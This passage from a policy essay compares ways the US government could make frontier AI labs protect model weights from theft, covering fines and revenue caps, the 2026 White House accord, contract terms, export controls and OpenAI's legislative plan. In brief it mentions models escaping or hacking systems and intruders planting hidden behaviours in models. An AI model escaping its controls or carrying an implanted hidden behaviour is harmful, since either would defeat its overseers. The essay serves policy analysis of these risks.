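The last row reverses the researchers' scale, which rates how well each model keeps the burden down. All the ratings are their judgement and seem to depend largely on how many developers each model would reach. Authorisation for federal use has the strictest requirement on paper. A developer whose AI model handles secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, whereas the government-enforced standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. Authorisation still gets a lower rating for security because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government.

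No lab is known to be able to meet that top requirement. Recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If those assessments are right, both companies could get at most the lowest of the three authorisations, which covers data such as personnel records. Agencies could then use their models for law enforcement or intelligence only by granting exceptions. An administration would therefore have to phase in the upper levels over several years.

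Government-enforced standards could reach too many developers. Under the proposal, the strictest duties would apply above 10^26 training operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Developers of models between 10^23 and 10^26 would have to meet basic controls and undergo yearly audits, and those below 10^23 would have to register their models and certify themselves. These thresholds are only illustrative, but the proposal gives no lower limit. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so a model of that size, now far behind the frontier, would require a yearly audit. Congress could avoid much of the burden on small firms by regulating only the top tier.

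An advantage of industry certification is that the people who know the systems best would write the rules. Developers might also be more willing to follow rules they helped write, whereas a government mandate could lead them to do the minimum. But Mitch and colleagues expect a consortium to keep its rules fairly lenient so that companies join. They also found that the industry bodies for the electricity grid and payment cards depend on government-authorised powers, which no AI industry body has. Their estimate of the burden is uncertain too, since they rate it as light in the summary but moderate in the detailed comparison.

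### How large a fine has to be

Under the government-enforced model, a lab that fails an inspection first gets a repair plan. It might have 90 days to fix a moderate problem and 30 to fix a critical one. The regulator can fine the lab if it misses the deadline. The illustrative fines run from $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as reporting an incident late, and from $500,000 to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. Fines for a critical violation, such as wilful negligence, start at $10 million and could increase by $5 million a day.

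If a critical violation lasts 30 days, the fine is $10 million plus $5 million a day, or $160 million in total. But the researchers would also cap a company's total fines at a fixed share of its annual revenue, for example 2 per cent. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap is $10 million. The initial penalty alone reaches that cap, so the daily penalties add nothing.

| Annual revenue | Cap at 2 per cent | Fine after 30 days | When the fine stops growing |
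|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $10 million | $10 million | Immediately |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million | After 2 days |
| $8 billion | $160 million | $160 million | After 30 days |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $160 million | After 78 days |

A daily penalty is meant to make each extra day of delay expensive. Once a company reaches the cap on its total fines, neither further delay nor another violation costs it anything more.

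A cap makes sense because $160 million would be nearly a third of the smallest company's revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a stolen model could do. A lab that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have a cap of zero. Congress could instead base the cap on revenue or spending on computing power, whichever is larger. The EU's AI Act avoids the same problem by setting its maximum fine at a share of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

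A fine also has to cost more than the lab saves by breaking the rule. If isolating a research network hypothetically cost $100 million and the fine were capped at $10 million, a lab would save $90 million by paying the fine instead. When repairs are expensive, the power to suspend work matters more than fines. Mitch and colleagues propose letting the regulator halt the training or deployment of frontier models until the lab fixes a critical problem. A suspension costs a large lab more than a small one, and it gives the lab a reason to finish the repair quickly.

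Regulators may be reluctant to take such a drastic step. The regulators in the RAND study mostly ask for repairs and seem to reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilfully negligent violations. That restraint does little harm as long as companies believe the regulator would eventually act. A law could make the threat more believable by allowing narrower suspensions, such as stopping work only on the system with the weakness.

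### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred promises to fines. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and brings in an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

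The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law later.

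For anyone worried about theft, a more serious limitation is that the controls seem aimed at models' behavior. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. "Cybersecurity" here seems to mean attacks that a model could carry out. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control at a lab works even if a spy could copy the lab's model weights. The accord deals better with escaping agents, and it covers models during training, which the EU's AI Act may not.

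The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, its members met representatives of the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
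| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the companies appear to be writing those standards themselves. A company could then choose a low standard and pass its audit easily, just as it can write a vague safety framework and comply with it.

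The accord still has some advantages over older arrangements. Meta signed it but was not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May. (Microsoft had an agreement but did not sign the accord.) The accord went from signatures to dates in about two months, far less time than Congress usually needs to pass a law. The board committee could also matter more than it seems, because under American company law shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. That makes a written report of a dangerous weakness harder for directors to set aside than a complaint from an engineer.

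The administration's support for outside evaluators is also new and may not last. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. She describes the accord as an attempt to respond to public concern about AI while avoiding new government rules. If that concern fades, the administration could let the dates pass without objecting.

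Officials can make the accord more useful without changing its text. Before the auditors begin, the task force could ask each company whether the audit will cover who can copy the model weights and how the company would notice a theft. A company that planned to leave these out would have to explain why its outside auditor shouldn't check how it protects its most valuable asset.

### Conditions on government contracts

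A government can also refuse to buy from labs with weak security. It needs no new law for this, because agencies already set security terms for their suppliers. In the RAND model, the White House budget office would issue a policy memo, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would turn it into a standard contract clause. Developers would get an authorisation for a set period, perhaps two years, and could lose it if they left serious problems unfixed.

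Current purchasing rules may miss the systems that matter most, which are the ones developers use to build their models. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through government-approved cloud services. This lets a developer sell to the government without applying the full set of security controls to its own development systems. Even if the approved service is well protected, a thief could copy the same weights from the research network, or an intruder could plant a hidden behaviour in the model before it reaches the service. A useful contract clause would therefore have to cover the places where the developer trains and stores the model.

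According to CNA, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different condition in May 2026. The government would test frontier models before release for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and deny contracts to companies whose models failed. The rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded lab with no sales, which a revenue threshold alone would miss. But because the review is about what a model can do, a lab could pass it and win a contract without having an insider-threat programme.

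Contract conditions put more pressure on developers with less income from other sources. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four developers were worth up to $200 million each. Losing the full amount would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue 2 per cent of one year's revenue, the same as the example cap on fines. It would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 40 per cent. The largest developers could give up the contracts if the terms became too expensive, though doing so might still hurt their reputation with banks and hospitals that pay attention to what the government buys.

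Suspending a supplier hurts the agency too, because it loses access to the model, so the threat is more believable if a competitor offers something similar. The threat is also more effective if labs believe it is really about security. President Trump threatened contractors with losing work for other reasons in both his June memorandum and his November order. A lab that might lose its contract over a political dispute has less reason to spend heavily on meeting the security terms.

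### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used a much more forceful measure on 12 June, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models. It lifted the controls on 30 June. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the controls affected Anthropic's own staff as well as customers abroad. The company briefly cut off its foreign employees from both models.

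No other American measure in 2026 is known to have so quickly changed who could use a frontier model. The legal basis is also strong. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department wide discretion, exempts most of its decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, and allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

But export controls govern who may receive a technology, not how well a company guards it. Under a control like this one, a carefully vetted French engineer loses access, while an American colleague whose password has been stolen keeps it. The thief will ignore the licensing requirement. A control can also distract a lab from its defences, because staff have to spend days sorting colleagues by nationality.

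The department could make the measure fit better by attaching security conditions to licences. The Biden administration took this approach in a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply with its main provisions. Such a rule would require developers to show that a foreign data centre could protect their best model before running it there. It would do less to protect weights that never leave the United States.

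Export controls also carry the greatest risk that a company will stop volunteering information, because the department that imposes them also runs CAISI. Anthropic kept cooperating after the June episode, and in September it said it was working with the government to give more partners access to its newest model. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether its engineers are now more careful about what they tell CAISI. A sudden control with no published standard also gives other labs little guidance on how to avoid one.

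### What OpenAI proposed to Congress

Developers also propose rules for themselves. OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation on 2 June 2026, and its most detailed section concerns CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, goes through the plan line by line.

OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationwide, build on them, and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Under its proposal, CAISI would become permanent. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

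Parts of the plan would improve on the state laws. Companies would have to protect their unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, whereas California only requires them to describe how they do so. They would also have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights, apparently even if nobody was hurt. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the security of frontier models and how companies monitor the models they use internally, and send their findings to CAISI.

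But the duty to protect weights is a single sentence that doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against or how much protection is required. The reporting duty applies to incidents "involving deployed models". On a narrow reading, OpenAI's own proposal wouldn't have required it to report the attack on Hugging Face that happened a month later, because the model mainly responsible was internal.

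Khan's main objection is that Congress could override state laws in a single sentence, but the evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors that would replace them don't exist yet and could take years to create. In the meantime, developers might face neither the state rules nor a working federal one. She cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident.

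The deadline also creates a problem when CAISI has too few staff for its workload, because it will miss more deadlines and more models will be released untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. She also questions why private firms should do the assessments. Outside assessors make sense when there are thousands of companies to examine, but with about five frontier labs, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

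Congress could let federal rules replace a state's rules only after CAISI has published its standards and completed its first assessments. Defenders of the plan can reasonably argue that one national rule would save companies from following several slightly different ones, and that a deadline protects a developer from an agency that delays a decision for months. OpenAI also says, reasonably, that CAISI should take on new duties only as it gets the money and people for them. None of these points requires Congress to override state law before CAISI has done this work. OpenAI would still get a single national system, and CAISI's supporters would have a strong reason to build it quickly.

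The most important disagreement may be over who decides whether a model can be deployed. Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI published its own. Khan compares Anthropic's framework to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The power to block deployment is a much stronger incentive than a duty to publish the results, particularly when the harm can't be undone. But both proposals, as she describes them, centre on the release of a model. A thief can steal the weights months before then, so a security rule has to apply from the start of training.

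### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's plan. Like that plan, the draft included a duty to report incidents. According to Khan, it implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current budget the Associated Press puts at $10 million. She thinks even $100 million might be tight, because CAISI would have to compete with the labs for experts and set up computers for classified work.

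The text was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comments and can rewrite before they introduce a bill. Obernolte has since sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the bill with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither is law, so a company planning its 2027 security budget has state laws and the accord to consider, but no new federal duty to protect its weights.

After Congress passed a bill, the Commerce Department would still have to write detailed rules, ask the public for comments and hire inspectors. The rules could easily take two years or more, during which the labs would probably train several generations of models. Congress could shorten the wait by putting a few basic requirements in the law itself, such as a register of every copy of a model's weights and two-person approval for making a new copy. It could leave the harder standards to the department.

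### Whether labs need military-grade protection

Some people think none of these measures is enough. They argue that the most capable states will assign their best intelligence officers to steal frontier models, and that no private company can stop them. Because a theft would harm the whole country, they say, the government should protect labs as it protects the designers of advanced weapons, with cleared staff, guarded buildings and isolated networks. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher similarly call the labs' security a national security responsibility. Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres would provide much of the equipment this protection requires.

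The leading labs' defences appear too weak to stop advanced state hackers. If stolen model weights could help a hostile state attack power grids or design weapons, the cost of better protection would look small.

The comparison with weapons makers is weaker. A company that builds missiles has a few government customers, who pay for its security through the price of the missile. A frontier lab serves millions of people over the internet, so the model that serves them can't run on a fully isolated network. A defence company also accepts the rules for classified work by choice, because it wants the contract. Mitch and colleagues note that firms can decline if the requirements are too burdensome, and that many small companies find the requirements a serious barrier. A lab that doesn't depend on government work might decline too, unless Congress made the protection compulsory.

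Military rules don't guarantee security either. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack American defence contractors, including Boeing, and steal data about military aircraft. The contractors had far more experience with foreign spies than an AI lab has.

Governments would do better to require protection that labs can build, and to tighten it on fixed dates, than to require SL5 immediately. An immediate SL5 requirement would either stop frontier training or, more likely, go unenforced. Congress could require SL3 for all frontier weights within a year and SL4 for the most dangerous unreleased models a few years later, and it could pay for the research that SL5 needs. Even SL3 would be an improvement if the recent assessments are right. Labs could apply the strictest measures only to unreleased weights and a few training methods, so that most researchers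 could work much as they do now.

### Which measure suits which situation

The table compares the measures by the labs they reach, their speed, their legal basis and the risk that companies will stop cooperating.

| Measure | Labs it reaches | Speed | Legal basis | Risk to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by Congress | All above the threshold | Probably years | Strongest, with normal court review | Labs may do the minimum, but can't leave |
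| Conditions on contracts | Those that sell to federal agencies | Probably months | Sound, but only for contractors | Labs can stop selling |
| Export controls | Any that Commerce selects | Days | Strong, with little court review | High, especially for voluntary reports to CAISI |
| White House accord | Its signatories, one of which mainly makes chips | About two months to the first dates | None | Low, since companies have little to fear |
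| Industry certification | Those that join | Slow at first, because no suitable body exists | The members' own agreement | Low until the consortium names a member that failed |

Legislation makes the most sense if officials believe a theft could cause catastrophic harm and the labs won't pay to prevent it unless forced. Mitch and colleagues think the choice among their models should depend mainly on how great the risk is and whether market incentives are enough to deal with it. A law also needs a regulator with the staff to enforce it. If Congress won't fund one, a short law with a few easily checked requirements would do more good than a long one that can't be enforced.

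Contract conditions suit a government worried about the models it uses itself, for example because a foreign state might tamper with a model that analyses intelligence. They work best when the government has more than one good supplier. They can also serve as a trial, because if two or three labs met a strict contract standard without slowing down much, other labs would find it harder to tell Congress that the same standard was impossible.

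Export controls are best for emergencies that involve a particular model and a foreign recipient. They are a poor substitute for a security standard, and using them as one would discourage developers from admitting weaknesses. When the department imposes a control, it could reduce the damage to trust by giving the developer written reasons, saying what the developer must do to have the control lifted, and letting it expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it.

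Voluntary collaboration is enough when a lab wants to improve and lacks only the means. An accord or a certificate suits companies that agree on what they should do but fear that competitors will save money by not doing it. This works only if each company can see whether the others kept their promises, so somebody has to publish the failures. The accord's January deadline is an early test of this approach. If most signatories have left the protection of weights out of their minimum standards, or won't say what the standards are, Congress will have a much stronger reason to write its own.
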